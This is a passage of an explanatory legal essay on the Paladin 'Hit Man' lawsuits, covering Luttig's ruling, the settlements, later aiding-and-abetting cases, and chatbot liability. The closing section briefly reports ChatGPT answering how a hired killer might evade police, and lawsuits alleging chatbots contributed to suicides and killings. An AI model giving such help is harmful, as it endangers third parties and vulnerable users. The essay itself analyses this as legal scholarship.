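Luttig assumed that a news report, however explicit, "could never serve as a basis for aiding and abetting liability", because its purpose is obviously to inform. For a novel, film or song he said "almost never", because it has an evident lawful purpose and the context shows that nobody produced it to help criminals. *Hit Man*'s author had first sent Paladin fiction, and if the same techniques had appeared in a novel, a court following Luttig would probably have dismissed the suit before trial.

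How far the ruling reaches other instruction manuals is less clear. Judge Luttig acknowledged that it "may not bode well" for books devoted entirely to techniques of violent crime. He did not decide whether a publisher is liable when criminals misuse instructions for something that is lawful, or lawful only in some circumstances. He thought such suits would rarely reach a jury without substantial evidence, like Paladin's concessions, that the publisher wanted the crimes to happen.

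The judges did not find Paladin liable. They left the claims for negligence and strict liability (responsibility without proof of fault) to the trial court. The opinion made those claims look weak, because Luttig had assumed, at least for lawful how-to books, that a publisher does not owe damages merely because it could foresee misuse. He also did not settle whether knowledge without purpose is ever enough, as Judge Agee noted in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025).

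### Did the judges read Brandenburg correctly?

Luttig had good scholarly support for separating advocacy from instruction. Thomas Emerson argued in a 1970 treatise on free expression, which the Department of Justice quotes, that the First Amendment should protect "advice" and "persuasion" but not "instructions" or "preparations". Laurence Tribe, whom Luttig cites, wrote in 1988 that the law need not distinguish between selling terrorists a bomb and publishing a manual on how to build one. Thomas Healy, cited by Hoffman in the *National Security Law Journal*, observed in 2009 that courts have generally not applied free-speech protections to criminal instructions.

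Emerson's view supports the ruling less than it first appears to, though. He distinguished between conveying an idea to someone and "actually participating with him in the performance of an illegal act." Paladin gave instructions, but it is much less clear that it participated in anything with a customer it knew only from a mail order. The Supreme Court's phrase about "preparing a group" raises the same doubt, since Paladin's customers were not a group in any ordinary sense. Luttig replied that a wide audience should not excuse someone who means to help criminals. Otherwise a publisher could openly set out to help people poison a city's water supply without being held responsible. That is a strong argument against complete immunity, but it depends on being sure of what the publisher intended.

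Luttig also overstated how purely instructional the book is. He wrote that there was "not even a hint" of abstract advocacy in the help Paladin gave, but the extracts at the start of his opinion include an argument that killing can be right, because the hit man meets a social need and is sometimes the only route to "personal" justice. Elsewhere he gives the better answer, that a few stray sentences of opinion cannot protect a whole manual. A bigger problem is that he let a jury count the book's encouragement, along with its instructions, as part of the help Paladin gave Perry. Encouraging someone to commit a crime at no particular time is close to what Brandenburg protects, so the instructions are the safer basis for liability.

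The most serious worry, raised by Kent Greenawalt, a legal scholar quoted by the Department of Justice, is that a jury might convict someone out of outrage at what he had published. Greenawalt wanted no punishment for publishing facts unless the evidence "leaves no possible doubt" that the purpose was to aid a crime. He was writing about criminal trials, but the department thought his concern applied even more directly to civil ones. *Hit Man* is about as likely to outrage a jury as any book could be. However, libel law already makes damages depend on a publisher's state of mind, and so does Brandenburg. Judge Gregory, dissenting from Agee's ruling, argued that a rule based on the speaker's own intent deters little innocent speech, because speakers know what they intend. Speakers may still be deterred because they cannot know what a jury will decide they intended.

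Luttig's opinion leaves unclear how much the result depends on the stipulations. He insists that a jury could find intent without them, but he also says that these "astonishing stipulations", together with the book's contents, made the case "unique in the law". The stipulations were enough to reverse the trial judge, so the four grounds for finding intent without them were an extra reason. The ruling is therefore strong authority against a publisher that admits it meant to help criminals, but weaker against one that denies it, as Paladin could still do at trial.

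### The Supreme Court declines to hear the case

Paladin asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, with support from the Horror Writers Association, ABC, NBC and others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Clears Way for Trial of ‘Hit Man’ Book Publisher* (1998), the publisher told the justices that he had not known or intended that anyone would use the book to kill. This claim is hard to reconcile with what Paladin had conceded for the motion under appeal.

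On 20 April 1998 the Supreme Court denied certiorari without comment or dissent. This left Luttig's ruling in force, and the case went back to the federal trial court in Greenbelt, Maryland. The denial did not mean that the justices agreed with Luttig. They turn down most cases and rarely explain why, and they could have been waiting for a verdict in this one. Reid reported that some people still expected them to take the case after a trial. Luttig's ruling bound federal trial courts in the Fourth Circuit's five states, but judges elsewhere could choose whether to follow it.

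Howard Siegel, who represented the families, told the Los Angeles Times that the message was "you can't commit a crime just because you are part of the media." Lee Levine, who represented Paladin, said he wasn't surprised and that the company would try again to have the suit dismissed before a jury heard any evidence. If that failed, he said, Paladin would be the first American publisher to stand trial over a reader's crimes. Lawyers on both sides did not expect to settle before trial, according to a correction the newspaper printed the next day because its original report had left out the word "not".

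## Why did the case settle before trial, and what followed?

The case returned to Judge Williams in the spring of 1998. The stipulations no longer applied, so the families would have to prove that Paladin had meant to help murderers. Paladin had more money for its defense than in 1996, because a Colorado judge had ruled that its insurer had to defend it and the insurer had agreed to pay until the case ended. Paladin's lawyers later wrote that with that money from the start, the company would have done better to gather evidence before seeking summary judgment.

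Luttig had ordered a trial, but the parties had not argued the details of Maryland law before him. Williams agreed with Paladin's lawyers that he could still decide what state law required the families to prove and whether they had enough evidence.

### What each side prepared to prove

Paladin's lawyers give the fullest account of these months in the same Media Law Resource Center article that explains the stipulations. They were writing about their own case, but they say frankly which arguments failed when they tried them on people without legal training.

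To dispute intent, Paladin planned to say that it had aimed the book at crime buffs and armchair adventurers, that major bookshop chains and libraries carried it, and that anyone ordering from the catalogue left a record, which Paladin was known to share with police. If the claim about bookshops is right, it weakens one of Luttig's grounds for finding intent, because he believed that readers typically had to order by post. But the lawyers decided that intent was "not the hill to defend before a jury" after most of the lay people readily concluded that Paladin had criminal intent. Telling them that the book was a pastiche nobody should take seriously had not helped.

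Paladin's lawyers could also argue that Paladin knew nothing about Perry's plans. They read rulings by several courts, including Maryland's, as requiring an accomplice to know what a particular wrongdoer intends. Even Robert Dean, who had prosecuted Perry and Horn, testified before the trial that Paladin lacked the intent required by Maryland criminal law. If Williams had accepted the argument about knowledge, he would in effect have had to rule for Paladin. But the lawyers did not count on him accepting it, given all that Luttig had written about intent.

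They put most of their effort into causation, and wanted the jury to decide whether the murders would have happened without *Hit Man*. The families planned to call Dean and the lead county detective, Craig Wittenberger, to testify that the book had substantially helped Perry. Paladin's lawyers hired a retired FBI agent to reinvestigate the crime, and between them they assembled a good deal of evidence on the other side:

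- Prosecutors had told Horn's jury that he was the "sole proximate cause" of the murders. Witnesses, including the people now suing Paladin, had testified that he would have gone ahead even without Perry.
- Perry had ignored some of the book's firmest advice. He checked in to the motel under his own name and telephoned his employer from near the scene.
- A ballistics expert from both criminal trials would not say that Perry had probably used a silencer, although Luttig had treated this as fact.
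- About ten years before the book came out, Perry had carried out armed robberies using gloves and a silenced pistol, and had shot a police officer while escaping. He then spent about seven years in prison, where, according to a retired warden, inmates often discussed methods like those in the book.
- Perry had been using his "case buster" business cards for at least a year before he ordered *Hit Man*. Dean thought the phrase was code for contract killing.

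Most of the lay people who heard this evidence decided that the book had played no part in causing the murders. A few disagreed and compared Perry to someone who buys a manual before building a patio, and who may ignore most of the instructions but would not have had the confidence to start without them. Their argument is reasonable. Perry ordered the manual even though he was an experienced criminal, and Paladin's evidence showed that he was capable of killing without it, but not that he would have taken this job without it.

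Because the evidence was so mixed, the standard of proof could have decided the case. Paladin asked that every point be proved by "clear and convincing evidence," the standard it said Maryland law required when a civil claim alleges a crime. The case ended without resolving that question.

Williams ruled on only a few matters before the trial date. He refused to have the jurors read the book before opening statements or to hold separate phases on liability and damages. He had not decided which experts could testify, or whether the jury could hear about other Paladin books and the crimes linked to them. By then, the families had dropped their claim that Paladin conspired with Perry and instead alleged a conspiracy to aid and abet.

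On 20 April 1999, two students murdered twelve classmates and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado, Paladin's home state. News reports said the killers had used instructions from the Internet, and a wave of copycat incidents and threats followed at other schools. Paladin asked Williams to postpone the trial because the coverage was likely to prejudice the jury. He refused at a hearing five days before the trial was due to begin.

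### The settlement

The two sides settled on Friday 21 May. The trial was due to open the following Monday, although Westword had given the date as Tuesday 25 May. Howard Siegel, the families' lawyer, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of ‘Hit Man’ Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying* that the survivors would receive money and that Paladin would take the book off the market and donate to two charities of the families' choosing.

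Neither side has confirmed the amount. Siegel said the survivors wanted it kept private, and the newspaper reported only a "multimillion-dollar settlement". Many accounts give $5 million, but Publishers Weekly described that figure as a rumour, and the Media Law Resource Center's *MediaLawLetter June 1999* (1999) attributes it to press reports.

Reports also conflict about the remaining copies. The June newsletter cites one report that Paladin would give them to the families and another that it had already sold all 700 copies in stock by the day of the announcement. Later accounts say that Paladin agreed to destroy about 700 copies and gave up its publishing rights, but neither term appears in these three reports from 1999.

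Jon Ford, Paladin's editorial director, said in a statement to Publishers Weekly that the company's insurer had decided it would be cheaper to settle than to pay for a trial and appeals. He said Paladin "had no say" in the decision and had to go along because it depended on the insurer's money. Lee Levine, one of Paladin's lawyers, told the Los Angeles Times that insurers were probably also wary of public anger about violence in the media after Columbine. Jonathan Kirsch, a publishing lawyer writing for the Independent Book Publishers Association, thought the insurer feared that a book that had sickened a panel of judges could lead a jury to award millions of dollars.

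These explanations are compatible, and none of them comes from the insurer. Cost alone could explain the decision to settle, since even winning would have been expensive and the families could have appealed. But the insurer could have made that calculation months earlier. The timing makes more sense if Columbine and the judge's refusal to postpone the trial had made a large verdict look more likely.

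The families' lawyers presented the settlement as a legal victory. Rodney Smolla called it a landmark that "draws a line in the law that had not been drawn before." Luttig had already drawn that line in his 1997 ruling, and a private settlement creates no precedent. Siegel compared the publishing industry's support for Paladin to the National Rifle Association's stand on guns.

Martin Garbus, an expert in publishing law, told Publishers Weekly that the settlement was "awful" and that withdrawing the book would only encourage more lawsuits. He said many books contained the same information, citing Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*. This supports Paladin's argument that Perry did not need the manual, but *In Cold Blood* is a poor comparison on intent, because Capote was telling the story of a murder, not instructing anyone to commit one.

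Peder Lund and his lawyer, Tom Kelley, had both wanted to fight the case in court, according to Westword's *Off Limits*. Lund said there that people have a right to read any book, whatever they think of its content, and that the publisher should not be held responsible. By then he was also annoyed that *Deliberate Intent*, a television film about the case, gave him a butler and a palatial English estate, when he said he owned "a very small cottage."

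No judge or jury ever found Paladin liable. Luttig had only sent the case to trial, and the parties settled before it began. The Los Angeles Times and Publishers Weekly both wrongly reported that a publisher had been "held liable" for a reader's crime for the first time, and people still repeat the phrase. Paladin agreed to stop selling the book, but no court banned it.

### What happened to Paladin and the book

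*Hit Man* stayed in circulation despite the agreement. According to the June newsletter, an anarchist group reportedly put the full text online around the time of the settlement. Second-hand copies and an electronic edition have been on sale since. AmmoLand's *Peder Lund, the “Most Dangerous Publisher in the World” has Died* (2017) says that anyone could by then buy the book on Amazon.

A new law led Paladin to drop more titles than the settlement did. In August 1999 Congress passed S. 606, which made it a crime to give someone information on making explosives, either intending that it be used in a federal crime of violence or knowing that the recipient intended to use it that way. In September the company dropped 87 titles, which had brought in about a tenth of its sales, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Paladin kills off part of its product line*. It also cut back its "Exotic Weapons"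 section and raised some prices.

Tina Mills, Paladin's marketing director, said the company had removed every title that would violate the new law. But the law depends on what the seller intends or knows about the buyer, so a book's subject alone would not make selling it illegal. Mills also said Paladin was "not willing to go through another lawsuit," which is a better explanation. Christopher Arthur was convicted under the same law, and Judge Agee decided his appeal in 2025.

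Paladin survived these losses, and after the cuts it still sold more than 700 titles and mailed its catalogue to 750,000 people. Lund died suddenly in Finland on 3 June 2017, and the company announced that it would close as a result. It stopped selling books and videos on 29 November that year, according to *Longtime gun publisher Paladin Press closing after nearly 50 years* (2017).

### The attack on Bobby Joe Wilson

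Paladin faced another lawsuit over *Hit Man*, this one about an attack that took place before the settlement. In 1998 Robert Goggin, who had separated from his wife, Bobby Joe Wilson, suggested to a friend, Robert Jones, that they have her killed and split her life insurance. Jones ordered *Hit Man* and other books from Paladin and planned the murder with a third man, Vincent Padgett. On 4 September Jones entered Wilson's home and tried to kill her. She survived. He also assaulted her young son, who was in bed beside her. All three men were convicted.

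Wilson sued Paladin and Lund in federal court in Oregon on 1 September 2000. She asked for $4.7 million, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *‘Hit Man’ publisher sued again by a victim of manual user* (2000). Her complaint lists 23 similarities between the attack and the book, but some of them, such as wearing tennis shoes and carrying a small torch, are hardly distinctive. She had better evidence in Jones's testimony at Padgett's trial that the two of them had relied on *Hit Man*, whereas the Maryland families had no comparable statement from Perry.

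Paladin made no stipulations about its intent this time. It again asked for summary judgment under the First Amendment, and in October 2001 a federal magistrate judge mostly refused. Coffin (2001), in *Wilson v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, adopted Luttig's analysis and agreed that a jury could find intent without an admission from the publisher. As a further ground, he cited Paladin's decision to keep selling the manual after learning of its role in the Maryland murders. On its own, that is stronger evidence of Paladin's knowledge than of its intent, but a jury might reasonably think worse of a publisher that kept selling a book after learning how a killer had used it.

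Coffin let the claims for aiding and abetting and for conspiracy go ahead, but dismissed those for negligence and for selling a defective product. He reasoned that aiding and abetting concerns a publisher's part in someone else's crime, whereas the dismissed claims would penalise the book's content and so had to satisfy *Brandenburg*. When he pressed Wilson's lawyers on how they would do that, their main evidence was that Paladin had intended to help, so the dismissed claims added nothing to the first two.

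Coffin also refused to release Lund from the suit. Lund was Paladin's president, only director and owner of 90 per cent of its shares, and Coffin suggested that Lund might have to pay if the company could not. The parties settled in 2002, so a jury never considered Paladin's intent in this case either.

Coffin's order partly answers the doubt about how much Luttig's ruling depended on the stipulations, because Coffin reached the same result without them. But it is one magistrate judge's decision, which other courts do not have to follow, and Coffin adopted most of Luttig's reasoning without testing it.

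### Later cases

Paladin's supporters had predicted that Luttig's ruling would soon be used against films and other entertainment. In 1998 a Louisiana appeals court cited it when reviving a lawsuit over Oliver Stone's *Natural Born Killers*. A young couple had shot a shop clerk and said they had modelled themselves on the film's murderers. Paladin's lawyers pointed to this suit as proof of the damage the ruling had done, and expected the precedent to come up in another suit over *The Basketball Diaries* and a school shooting in Kentucky. Both suits failed. In 2002 the Louisiana court held that the First Amendment protected Stone's film, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the Kentucky case. Luttig had predicted roughly this outcome for copycat cases, although the makers of *Natural Born Killers* spent years in court first.

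The Supreme Court has since taken a narrow view of aiding and abetting in two unanimous decisions that did not involve publishers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for letting the group use their platforms. The Court rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. The Court held that the companies would have had to want the illegal sales to succeed, and that knowing some dealers broke the law was not enough.

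Neither decision overrules Luttig's. Both interpret federal statutes and neither involved the First Amendment, whereas the families sued under Maryland law. But the justices drew on general principles of accomplice liability that state courts also use, and a publisher in Paladin's position would cite them. Paladin had filled a single order from a stranger, which looks much like the ordinary business dealings that the justices were reluctant to punish. The families would reply that Paladin wanted its customers to commit murder, but they would have to prove it.

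McHugh (2026) connects the case with artificial intelligence in *When The AI Says To Kill*, which begins with Perry and *Hit Man* before turning to lawsuits over suicides and killings in which chatbots allegedly played a part. McHugh calls the book "an inert object" that could not adapt to its reader, whereas a chatbot can respond to a particular person's plans and weaknesses. That makes a chatbot's help more like an accomplice's, but Adam Kunz, a scholar of cults whom McHugh interviewed, argues that coercion legally requires intent, which AI cannot yet have. Someone relying on Luttig's ruling would therefore probably have to show that the developer wanted its users to commit crimes. That would be difficult, especially if the company had trained its chatbot to refuse to help with crimes. When McHugh asked ChatGPT in April 2026 how a hired killer might avoid the police, it answered, but by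 July it refused.

Most of the chatbot suits make claims that do not require this kind of intent. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (Ayanian, 2026) lists defective products, negligence and wrongful death among the theories in recent cases against OpenAI. Coffin dismissed the first two kinds of claim in Wilson's suit. If courts treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech, they could dismiss them here too, and AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that most such claims would then fail unless they met the incitement test.

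Courts may not treat a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide. Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* that Conway wrote that the companies had failed to explain why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. She also refused to dismiss the claim that Google had aided Character.AI's alleged misconduct. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle that suit and several others.
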